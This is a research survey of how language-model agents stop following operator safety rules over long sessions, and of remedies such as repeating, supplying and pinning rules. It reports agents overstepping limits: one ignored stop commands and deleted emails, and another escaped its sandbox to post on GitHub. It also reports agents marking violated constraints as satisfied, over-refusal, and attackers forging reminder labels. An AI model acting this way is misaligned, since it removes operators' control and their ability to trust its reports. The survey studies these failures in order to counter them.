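# Countermeasures against length-dependent safety decay in language model agents

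## How safe behavior weakens over a long run, and what counts as restoring it

A language model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or an email account, and reading the results. Whoever runs it usually sets safety rules at the start, such as asking before deleting anything or keeping customer data inside the company. Agents often follow these rules early in a session and break them later. Length-dependent safety decay is this fall in adherence, the share of test cases in which the agent obeys a rule, as the session gets longer. The violation rate is the share in which it breaks the rule. Researchers and developers have tried to counter the decay by repeating the rules, protecting them when software shortens the session history, sending the agent reminders, increasing the weight the model gives to the rules, checking the agent's actions from outside,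 and training the model on long histories.

### The agent loop and the growing context

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex to describe how a language model agent runs. A program around the model, the agent harness, assembles a text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested tool, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text again. This repeats until the model writes a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls. When the user replies, the harness includes the earlier exchange in the next text.

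The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output. Its length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. The operator's instructions, called the system prompt, come first. Codex labels each item with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight its content should have. Even a rule with the highest-priority role is still text in the same sequence as the log files and web pages that arrive after it.

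Attention determines how strongly that stretch of text influences the next output. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it scores the tokens already in the context and converts the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to one and determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation. A real model does this many times, across many layers, with different weights each time. The weights always add up to one, so a fifty-token rule has to share that total with whatever tools and users have added since. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* compares this to a budget that every new token depletes a little. It also notes that training data contain more short sequences than long ones, so models get less training on connections across a long context.

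A long run can have a short context if the harness keeps summarizing or discarding what came before. The agent may then break a rule late in the run even though its context is no longer than it was at the start. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, separates the number of steps a task requires from the number of tokens a model can attend to at once.

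### Diluted, deleted or overridden by example

Dilution occurs when a rule loses influence while it is still in the context, because more text competes with it. In the robot-control work *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the instruction not to touch an obstacle is near the start of the context, which has grown to tens of thousands of tokens by the time the arm approaches the obstacle. Xu and colleagues did not vary the length on its own, so their case illustrates the situation but does not prove the cause. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) comes closer to a test. It found that models that handle both text and images refused harmful requests less often as tool calls accumulated. Inserting the original request and image again at the point of the final decision lowered the rate of failed refusals by 7.6% on average. That supports dilution as one cause,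 but the effect is modest, so there may be others. The diluted text in this experiment was also the user's harmful request, whereas operators mostly worry about a diluted rule.

Compaction can remove a rule altogether. When the context approaches its limit, the harness summarizes or drops older parts of the history. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The instruction worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in Yue's words, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, "it lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent then tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop, and attributes the compaction explanation to Yue. Anthropic warns more generally that a summary that cuts too much can lose details whose importance appears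 only later. A safety rule can easily be such a detail, since it may have no bearing on the work until the agent is about to break it. Chen and colleagues make this point when they discuss *Governance Decay* (2026), which tested how compaction erases constraints. In Codex, compaction replaces the list of conversation items, including any rule a user typed there, but the base instructions are protected because they travel in a separate field.

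The third cause is the agent's own record, because a language model tends to continue the patterns it finds in its context. If an agent that must ask before each payment once pays without asking, its context then contains an example of paying without asking. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tried to separate this copying from the effect of distance from the system prompt. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set a final goal of cutting emissions, but told them to pursue profit first and switch back later. Most agents got worse at switching back as the profit phase got longer. The researchers then replaced the profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift fell substantially for nearly all models, which suggests that distance was not the main cause. In another variant, they kept the user messages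 but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences. The agents drifted more when the context contained more of these sentences. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for copying suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The four models they tested date from 2024.

Models differ a great deal in how often they continue harmful behavior already in their history. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on short scenarios whose history contained three harmful actions, with two safe and two unsafe options for the next step. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe step in none of 100 scenarios, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 76. Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the options changed places, so some of its original rate reflects their order.

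A correct earlier action can also lead to a later violation. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that decide, item by item, whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. After a model had correctly deleted a file whose legal hold was over, it became more likely to delete a later file whose hold was still active. In the most affected of 13 models, the share of episodes without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. Editing the history to show that the model had skipped the first file made it more likely to skip the second as well. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, and did more than restating the rule wherever the two were compared. An agent that copies its own precedent may still have the rule in its context but misjudge whether it applies,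 so repeating the rule, a natural remedy for dilution, may help less here.

Another countermeasure is to shorten the history the model sees. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models sustained a long task better when the context held only the most recent turns, since they then saw fewer of their own past errors. This works for tasks that don't depend on early turns, but a safety rule given at the start still matters later. Clearing the history to stop a model from copying its errors can therefore delete the rule too, unless the harness keeps it.

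### What padding does to refusals

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on length in *When Refusals Fail*. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to the context of tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents are asked to use simulated tools for harmful tasks, such as fraud or disinformation, or for harmless counterparts. To avoid testing planning ability, they used the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool. They used a rubric to score how much of the task the agent completed and a second language model to judge whether it had refused. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task description.

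| Model | Context window | Harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | score fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | steep drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, zero at 200,000 | fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | fell by 10 points | dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit |
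| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond | very high throughout |

The paper reports that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate falls, but it gives two different end points. The abstract puts the rate at about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section puts it at half the starting rate, or about 40%. The drop in the model's task scores is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of long-context decline as gradual, with no sudden fall.

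GPT-4.1-nano refused eight times as often at 200,000 tokens, and its score on harmful tasks fell to a third. But it also lost half its score on harmless tasks, so the first two changes may not mean that it became safer. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it refused less often than at 200,000, while its abilities kept deteriorating. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of these refusals. The refusal rate alone cannot show whether an agent recognizes a harmful request or has stopped functioning.

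The type of padding affected GPT-4.1-nano but had little effect on Grok 4 Fast. GPT-4.1-nano's completion rate on harmful tasks was highest with fiction, somewhat lower with encyclopedia articles on the topic, lower again with random tokens, and lowest with other task descriptions that it had to ignore. Both models' performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which kept the task description close to the point where the agent acted. This result concerns task completion, so experiments on repetition are needed to test whether a safety rule also works better when it is close to that point.

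The researchers also found that in a small share of cases, the agent refused only after making one or more tool calls. The proportion of these delayed refusals grew with length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for a victim's address and then declines to write the threatening letter counts as having refused, but it may already have done part of the harm.

These results are good evidence that length alone can change how agents behave, but weaker evidence about its effect on safety rules. The refusals came from the models' training rather than from a rule in the system prompt. The padding arrived as one block, so no context was compacted and the agent had no history of its own actions to copy. The model providers' filters may account for some of the refusals, and the four models are now at least a generation old.

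### Breakdowns that did not follow the length of the context

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Its agents ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of two dollars. A run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, but the harness showed the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens. Every model failed in some runs. Typically the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived when it had not, failed to restock the machine, and then tried to deal with an emergency that did not exist. In one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

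These breakdowns did not cluster around the time the context filled up, as they should have if a filling context caused them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales on day 102 on average, 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167. Chen and colleagues cite the finding as a sign that memory capacity alone does not explain such failures. They also stress that runs either go well or collapse, and that few decline smoothly.

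The finding rests on a correlation over nine averages, each from five runs, which is weak evidence. The cap of 30,000 tokens also kept the agents below the range where Hadeliya and colleagues saw the sharpest losses, so the two experiments hardly overlap. Length did have some effect, since in a side experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than agents with a smaller one. Vending-Bench also measures whether a business keeps selling, not whether an agent follows a safety rule. It does show that an agent can fail badly over a long run because it misreads something early and keeps building on the mistake. A remedy aimed only at the number of tokens would not prevent such failures.

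Results are also mixed when length is measured in turns. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same scenarios with limits of 4 and 10 turns, and the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. Most of the rise came from one category, which tests errors that accumulate over several steps and where the rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. Across the other 14 categories combined, it rose from 30.9% to 35.5%, with small or inconsistent changes in individual categories. The scenarios included an attacker that adapted to the agent's replies, so the higher limit increased both the amount of text and the pressure on the agent.

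### Measuring whether adherence came back

A remedy for decay has to make adherence late in a run higher than it is at the same point in an untreated run, which shows that the remedy had an effect. It also has to bring adherence close to its level in a short run, and any remaining gap shows how much of the loss is left.

Here is an invented example. An agent obeys a rule in 73% of short runs and in 33% of long ones. (The two figures match a measured decline in adherence to prohibitions, rules that forbid an action, between turn 5 and turn 16 in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*; the remedy is made up.) With the remedy, the agent obeys in 63% of long runs. The decay cost 40 points and the remedy won back 30 of them:

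recovered share = (63 − 33) / (73 − 33) = 30 / 40 = 75%

A careful experiment includes a fourth measurement, adherence in the short run with the remedy on. If that figure were 90%, the remedy would have made the agent more obedient in both short and long runs, but adherence would still fall by 27 points between them. That improvement may be well worth having, but it leaves much of the decay in place. The recovered share is also unreliable when little adherence was lost, because a few chance results can move it from 0% to 100%.

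The absolute level matters as much as the share. At 63%, the agent still breaks the rule in 37 of 100 cases, and a long run gives it many chances to do so. Tian and colleagues calculate that if an agent wrongly grants a forbidden request 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, at least one violation becomes more likely than not after 14 attempts.

Testers also have to keep watching after the first correct refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that had refused a dangerous request carried it out later in the same session. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The short-run baseline helps testers avoid blaming length for every late violation. OpenAI describes a long-running model that was told to post its results only to Slack but spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them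 on GitHub, because other instructions for the task asked for that. Such a conflict between instructions could produce the same violation in a short run.

### New failures a remedy can cause

The first thing to check in a remedy is over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of actions that the rules allow, because an agent that refuses everything never breaks a prohibition. Over-refusal can be hard to avoid. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta and Saha (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in five models and artificially strengthened it. Unsafe tool calls almost disappeared, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. A remedy can also lower task success without causing any refusals, if it distracts the agent or takes up room in the context. Since long runs reduce task success anyway, a fair test compares treated and untreated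 runs of the same length on harmless tasks.

Rules also change during a run. When a Codex user changes the permissions, the harness appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the old message in place. A remedy that keeps inserting the original text would bring back a rule that no longer holds. The agent would then refuse actions the user has since allowed or, worse, take actions the user has since forbidden. Heavy emphasis on the instructions can also make the agent repeat them in its output, so that a line from the system prompt ends up in a customer's email or a source file.

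An attacker can try to use any new channel for rules. If the harness marks its reminders with a fixed label, an attacker can put the same label on a web page that the agent reads. If the harness restores certain passages word for word after each compaction, it will also restore any false rule that an attacker has inserted into them.

Finally, countermeasures that add text raise the cost of a run, because the extra text has to be processed on every later call. Model providers can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of the context stays exactly the same. Bolin explains that this keeps the cost of a session roughly proportional to its length, whereas without reuse it grows with the square of the length. Adding a reminder at the end preserves this saving, but editing text near the start loses it. Checks that use a second model cost even more. Tian and colleagues found that judging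 each deletion or refund in a clean context helped, but it required an additional model call for every item the agent was about to release.

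## Repeating the rules at fixed intervals

Re-injection means inserting a rule into the context again during a run, for example every ten turns. By 2024, researchers had tried repeating the system prompt as a baseline for a method that changes the model's attention. Yeran Gamage's April 2026 paper *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* proposes choosing the interval by measuring how many turns a model follows a rule, then repeating the rule before that point. Gamage measured the decline in compliance but not the effect of repetition, so the evidence on whether repetition works comes from other experiments.

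### Eight formatting rules in a debugging session

Gamage's agents investigated a simulated fault in a web application, using tools that returned prepared logs and files. At turn 2, the user told the agent to read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements: start every response with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag, and include an incident ID. Five were prohibitions: no bullet points, no headers, no code blocks, no first person, and no "however". The user kept telling the agent to continue until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, then asked for a detailed report on the incident. A program checked the report against the rules by matching text.

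The sessions came in three versions, or arms. In the control arm, the agent had only three basic tools. A second arm added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third replaced these with 20 descriptions of neutral monitoring tools, to separate the effect of content from that of length. Gamage reports 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers, usually 30 for each combination of model, arm and turn.

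In the control arm, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16. It included the incident ID in every trial at every turn tested. The table shows adherence to the ban for the four models whose results Gamage recorded rule by rule.

| Model | Added cloud tools | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
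| Mistral Large 3 | no | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | yes | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | no | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 | yes | 10% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 3% | 7% |
| Nemotron 120B | no | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Nemotron 120B | yes | 43% | 37% | 40% | 23% | 33% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | no | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
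| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |

Gemma 4 31B broke the ban in only 2 of 363 trials. Gamage suggests several possible reasons, including that the provider's servers might re-insert the system prompt. That guess does not fit the design, because the rules were in the policy file, not the system prompt. Their placement also limits how far the results apply to operators' rules in general, since a model may give less weight to a file it has read than to its system prompt.

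Gamage attributes the contrast to the agent's own replies. Each reply that includes an incident ID is an example for the next one, whereas a reply that obeys a ban on bullet points leaves nothing to copy. The prohibition therefore depends on the policy text at turn 2, which can be diluted. Gamage concedes that the study's design cannot separate the effect of dilution from that of copying earlier violations.

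The contrast is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the control arm, Mistral's compliance with three of its five prohibitions stayed at 87% or more at every depth. Compliance fell sharply only for the bans on bullet points and code blocks, and both formats suit a detailed technical report. Qwen added the required audit tag in fewer than half of the trials at every depth. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, even found that models broke prohibitions less often than any other type of rule. When revising research proposals over six turns, they failed to satisfy 2.5% of prohibitions, against 19.8% of limits on resources. The deciding factor may be whether a rule suppresses something the model tends to do anyway.

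For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether the report broke at least one rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in nearly every trial from turn 5 on, which left little room for further decline. In the control arm, Claude Sonnet 4's violation rate rose from 16% at turn 5 to 27% at turn 25. Gamage acknowledges that the study didn't test whether compliance with a rule such as "never reveal API keys" declines in the same way.

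### Safe Turn Depth

Gamage defines a model's Safe Turn Depth as the turn at which its adherence to a rule crosses 50%. Because the trials covered only six depths, the formula draws a straight line between the two tested turns on either side of the crossing:

Safe Turn Depth = t₁ + (a₁ − 50) / (a₁ − a₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ is the last tested turn with adherence above 50%, and a₁ is the adherence at that turn. The next tested turn is t₂, with adherence a₂. With the added cloud tools, Mistral obeyed the ban on bullet points in 53% of trials at turn 10 and in 37% at turn 13:

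10 + (53 − 50) / (53 − 37) × (13 − 10) = 10 + 3/16 × 3 = 10.6 turns

The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns, so the data hardly distinguish a model that needs a reminder every five turns from one that needs it every fifteen.

For Qwen 3.5, Gamage gives 7.1 turns. The paper defines Safe Turn Depth on the arm with added tools, but this figure matches the control arm, where adherence was 60% at turn 5 and 36.7% at turn 10:

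5 + (60 − 50) / (60 − 36.7) × (10 − 5) = 7.1 turns

With the added tools, Qwen obeyed the ban in only 10% of trials at turn 5, the first measurement. Adherence was already below the threshold by then and may never have been above it. An operator who followed Gamage's advice to repeat the rule at least every seven turns would first repeat it after adherence was already too low.

The larger problem is the 50% threshold, at which the agent breaks the rule half the time. An interval just below the Safe Turn Depth therefore allows frequent violations. Gamage recommends an interval of at most ten turns for Mistral, which in the control arm already broke the ban in 27% of trials at turn 5 and in 47% at turn 10. An operator can use a stricter threshold in the same formula. At 70%, Mistral's limit in the control arm drops to 5.8 turns. At 90%, the formula gives no limit, because Mistral did not reach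 that level of adherence at any tested depth. A ban on disclosing passwords would need a threshold well above 90%.

It is also unclear whether the interval should be counted in turns. In Gamage's regression, the number of tokens in the context predicted failures, while the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction. Gamage therefore suggests converting the limit into a token budget, about 15,000 tokens for Mistral, after which the harness ends the session or resets the context. But the results with neutral tools suggest that content matters as well as length. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the only models tested with neutral tools, Gamage attributes 62% and 100% of the added tools' effect to the subject matter of their descriptions. An interval measured with one set of tools may therefore be wrong for another set of equal length.

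### A claim the trials did not test

None of the study's three arms repeated the rules. The full paper nevertheless states that repeating them before the Safe Turn Depth "restores compliance without retraining", and the abstract at the International Conference on Machine Learning even presents this as a finding of the study.

The reported conditions also account for every trial in the dataset that Gamage describes as complete, so none of the trials tested repetition and the claim is a prediction. Testing twelve models in two arms at six depths, with 30 trials per combination, gives 4,320 trials. Extra runs with four of the models bring the total to 4,416, and the arm with neutral tools accounts for another 360.

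Repeating a rule is meant to bring it close again to the point where the agent writes its answer, as it was at turn 5. But at turn 16 the context also contains a dozen more replies, some with bullet points, and repetition doesn't remove them. Even if it worked as predicted, it would presumably only bring Mistral back to the 73% of turn 5.

### Supplying the rules at every turn

The shortest possible interval is one turn, and three experiments have tested it or something close to it. In *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents planned household tasks such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Constraints, such as having no iron in the house, were hidden at first. When a plan violated one, a simulated user revealed it and the agent had to plan again. Agents often violated constraints they already knew about. The researchers then repeated the test with four models, appending every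 revealed constraint to the input at each turn. The share of tasks that ended with a plan satisfying all constraints typically rose by 5 to 15%. Accuracy, which also required the plan to be workable and effective, rose by less than 3% for three of the four models.

The first figure is the relevant one for a safety rule because it measures whether the agent keeps to its constraints. Repetition improved it, and the small rise in accuracy suggests that repetition did not make the agent worse at the task. However, the sessions averaged only about four to six turns, so the test provides little evidence about long runs. Another experiment in *AdaPlanBench* showed that new text can easily displace old constraints. When the researchers told agents what was wrong with the quality of their plans, accuracy rose by around 10%, but the share of valid plans fell by roughly 20% for two proprietary models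 and 40% for two open ones. If a harness repeats only some of the rules, agents might similarly follow the others less often.

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) used conversations of four to eight turns in which users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. Without help, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 89% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. On a separate set of conversations, supplying a correct list of the current rules at every turn raised average adherence from 80% to 88%. That average covers all turns, so it doesn't show whether the list slowed the decline or improved adherence throughout. The harness has to supply the list, because when the researchers asked the model to keep its own, adherence fell from 79% to 59% and the lists were correct only 0.3% of the time.

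The third experiment, from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026), covers newer models and slightly longer conversations. Zhu and Yuan gave each model one lasting rule and tested it at up to 12 turns. An answer counted as a success only if it obeyed the rule and did what the user asked. Their remedy restated the rule at every turn, converted it into a condition a program could check, and let the model retry up to twice when the check failed. At turn 12, the success rate rose from 88% to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 54% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Yuan attribute 62% of the recovery to the restated text alone.

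Gemini's success rate without the remedy was only 64% at turn 3, so the treated model did better at turn 12 than the untreated model did near the start. The remedy evidently made Gemini more obedient in general. Without a treated measurement at turn 3, it is unclear how much of the decline remained. The sizes of the gains should also be read with some caution, because the design implies 25 pass-or-fail results at each depth, which cannot produce the reported 54%.

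Zhu and Yuan also checked whether the models had forgotten the rule. They copied the conversation just before each failure and asked the model to state its instructions. The model stated the rule correctly in 70 of 79 cases. Evidently, a model can recite a rule on request even when the rule has too little influence on its next answer. Placing the rule closer to that answer seems to increase its influence.

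Some of the gain from a reminder may not come from its content. *ContextEcho* (2026) inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens into long coding sessions. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and gave an example of a correctly formatted reply. Adherence on four other formatting tasks rose by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo with the same structure and no reminder of identity worked just as well. A test of repeated reminders therefore needs a control group that receives unrelated text of the same length and form.

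The number of rules also affects how well reminders work. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models had to follow formatting rules while working on another task in a single turn. Emphasizing a rule and repeating it at the end restored adherence to 90–100%, but the reminder became unreliable when several rules applied at once. Operators' policies usually contain many rules.

### How often to repeat

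Dividing the session into equal intervals assumes that adherence declines steadily and that each repetition resets it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a different picture. They measured how far the word predictions of small models playing customers in shopping and airline conversations diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for behavior that kept to the customer's goal. Divergence did not grow without limit. It settled around a level that differed between models, which the researchers estimated by fitting a line to the change from one turn to the next:

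change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

When b is negative, divergence tends to move toward −a/b, whether it starts above or below that level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the goal was restated at turns 4 and 7. Divergence usually dropped right after a reminder but sometimes rose again later.

The equation implies that if each reminder lowers divergence by δ and the harness sends one every k turns, the long-run average divergence falls by δ / (k × |b|). Halving the interval would double this reduction, provided that every reminder works equally well.

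In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) test that assumption, though with a role instead of a rule. Their models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in conversations of 28 turns. Four language models rated how strongly the symptoms showed, from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. When the harness repeated the full role description after turns 8, 16 and 24, the final rating was 13.2. The recovered share is therefore (13.2 − 7.6) / (27.5 − 7.6), or 28% of the loss. A two-sentence pointer to the system prompt, sent on the same schedule, was less effective than the full text.

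Leins and colleagues then repeated the description five times, after turns 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The average fall between ratings barely improved, from 2.19 points to 2.12. On the original schedule, ratings had risen by an average of 0.82 points over intervals that followed a repetition and fallen by 5.19 over the others. If each of the five repetitions had produced the same small rise, the decline should nearly have stopped after turn 8. Some of the rise was probably a rebound from the preceding drop, and the rises did not accumulate when repetitions came more often. The two schedules ran separately, and the comparison is only descriptive. The harness also removed each repetition after one reply, so the effect might last longer if the copies stayed in the context. Leins and colleagues found no overall advantage in timing the repetitions by detected drift.

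Reminders at a fixed interval can also start too late. Kruthof tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a simulated user who pushed for more novel and more elaborate research proposals. The share of proposals that stretched or broke at least one constraint rose from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, and then only to 87% by turn 5. If the rules were repeated every seven or ten turns, the first reminder would come after nearly all of that increase. There was no such jump under a neutral prompt to continue, which suggests that it can be better to repeat the rules when the user makes a demanding new request than after a set number of turns.

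The interval may need to shrink later in a session. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes SEQUOR, a test in which models had to obey rules from real conversations for 50 turns. Replacing a rule halfway through restored adherence to its initial level, but adherence then declined faster than before. This evidence is indirect, because the replacement was a new rule rather than a repetition, but it suggests that an interval based on measurements from the first twenty turns could be too long for the next twenty.

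Repeating the rules may also add little to a good first instruction. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would endorse a user's unsupported beliefs over 12 turns. Periodic reminders to stay grounded lowered the endorsement score by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. A single safety instruction at the start did about as well, differing by 0.03 points. The pilot used only nine simulated users, so it could have missed a modest advantage for repetition, and 12 turns may be too few for one to appear.

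Developers also have a practical reason to limit repetition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose harness sends certain reminders at most two or three times so they don't become noise. Those reminders cover things like unfinished to-do items, and a safety rule may justify more repetition.

### When the history already contains violations

An operator often notices the decline only after the agent has broken a rule. By then, the conversation contains an example of the agent breaking it, and the repeated text has to outweigh that example. Zhu and Yuan tested this by following each failure with a message that restated the rule, declared it active, and asked the model to comply again. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully in 53% of its 47 failed conversations, partly in another 28%, and not at all in 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered fully in 9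 of 12. Across all the models, 49 of 79 conversations recovered fully.

Repeating the rules can therefore work after a violation, though far from always. The recovery rates may also overstate the reminder's effect, because they do not exclude cases where the model would have obeyed the rule in its next answer anyway.

Kruthof's results vary more between models. In one condition, the researcher prompted the model to review the original brief after turns 2 and 4, when many proposals had already departed from it. The share of final proposals that departed from a constraint the model could still state fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It stayed at about 92% for Llama 3.3 70B and about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of these departures stretched a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. In 229 cases, a final checklist included the constraint that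 the proposal had departed from. The model marked that constraint as satisfied in 223 of them and never flagged a problem.

Such a model already has the rule, so repeating it adds nothing. The model lacks the information that its current work breaks the rule. The status labels that helped Tian and colleagues' small models supplied similar missing information. A harness could also remove or correct the replies that broke the rule before repeating it. Gamage proposed but did not run a related experiment, which would test the agent late in a session with a history in which it had obeyed every rule.

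### Outdated rules and the cost in tokens

The clearest new failure is that models go back to following rules the user has since changed. Zhu and Yuan tested this with seven models and five scenarios. When the models saw only the conversation, including the user's change, they followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the harness also supplied the outdated rule, they followed it in 26 of 35 (74%). When the harness supplied an updated list instead, they followed the old rule in none. Repetition thus strengthens the influence of whatever text the harness supplies, so the harness needs a reliable way to detect changes before it repeats the rules. It should also keep its own copy of the rules, as pinning does, because a summary may have altered the copy in the history.

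Mentioning withdrawn rules to cancel them makes the model follow them more often. Varshney and Yadav compared a list of current rules with one that also named the withdrawn rules under a heading telling the model not to follow them. The model still followed a withdrawn rule in 13% of responses with no list, 15% with only the current rules listed, and 38% with the withdrawn rules named as well. The difference between the first two results is within the margin of error. The repeated text should contain only the rules that currently apply.

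Repeating a short rule adds few tokens and little delay. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, which used conversations of fewer than 2,000 tokens, restating one rule at every turn increased token use by about 13% and response time by 8%. With checks and retries included, the total increase in token use was between 18% and 47%. It was largest for Gemini, which failed most often.

In a long session, the overhead of repeating the rules depends on whether old copies stay in the context. If they do, a 200-token policy, about the length of Gamage's, repeated every ten turns adds 2,000 tokens to the context by turn 100. If the harness calls the model once per turn and the provider reuses no earlier computation, the model processes the first copy 91 times, the second 81 times, and so on, for a total of 92,000 extra tokens. Reuse avoids most of that computation. A 5,000-token policy repeated at every turn would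 add 500,000 tokens, more than many context windows hold, and the repeated rules would dilute everything else in the context. The harness can avoid this by deleting the previous copy each time, but then it can reuse less of the earlier computation.

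## Protecting the rules when the history is summarized

A harness can repeat a rule only if it still has the exact wording, and compaction can destroy the copy in the history. Pinning avoids this by exempting the rule from compaction and restoring it word for word afterwards. In Shiyang Chen's June 2026 paper *Governance Decay*, agents that never broke a rule while it was visible broke it in 30% of episodes after compaction, but in none when the harness pinned it.

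### Why summaries omit standing rules

In most harnesses, the model itself writes the summary that replaces the history. The model tends to keep what the next step requires, such as the goal, the state of the files and any open problems. In an example from Chen, a company bans emails to outsiders, and its agent refuses to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The agent then works on other things until compaction replaces the early conversation with a summary that omits the ban. When the user asks again, the agent sends the contract.

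Asking the model to include the rules in its summary does not reliably keep them there. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used the open-source coding harness OpenCode with a summarization prompt that explicitly asks for constraints that should persist. Their agents had to rebuild an existing program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of these three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

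The losses accumulate because the model writes each summary from the previous one and nothing restores a lost rule. The first summary in a run omitted 0.92 rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Only some runs reached a tenth summary, so a different mix of models may explain part of the rise.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature requirement by reading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. This loss can go unnoticed in task scores, which hardly changed for the two models with million-token windows when the harness compacted more often. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction,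 so the lost rules cannot explain why they began.

### Nine rules and a forbidden request

Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, tests whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. Each scenario begins with a message that states the rule. A series of harmless tasks then fills the context until the harness compacts it. Finally, the user makes a request that the agent would normally fulfil by breaking the rule. The request includes all the necessary data, so missing information can't be why an agent declines. The agent has to answer with a tool call, and a program checks whether the call has the forbidden effect, such as sending an email to an outside address.

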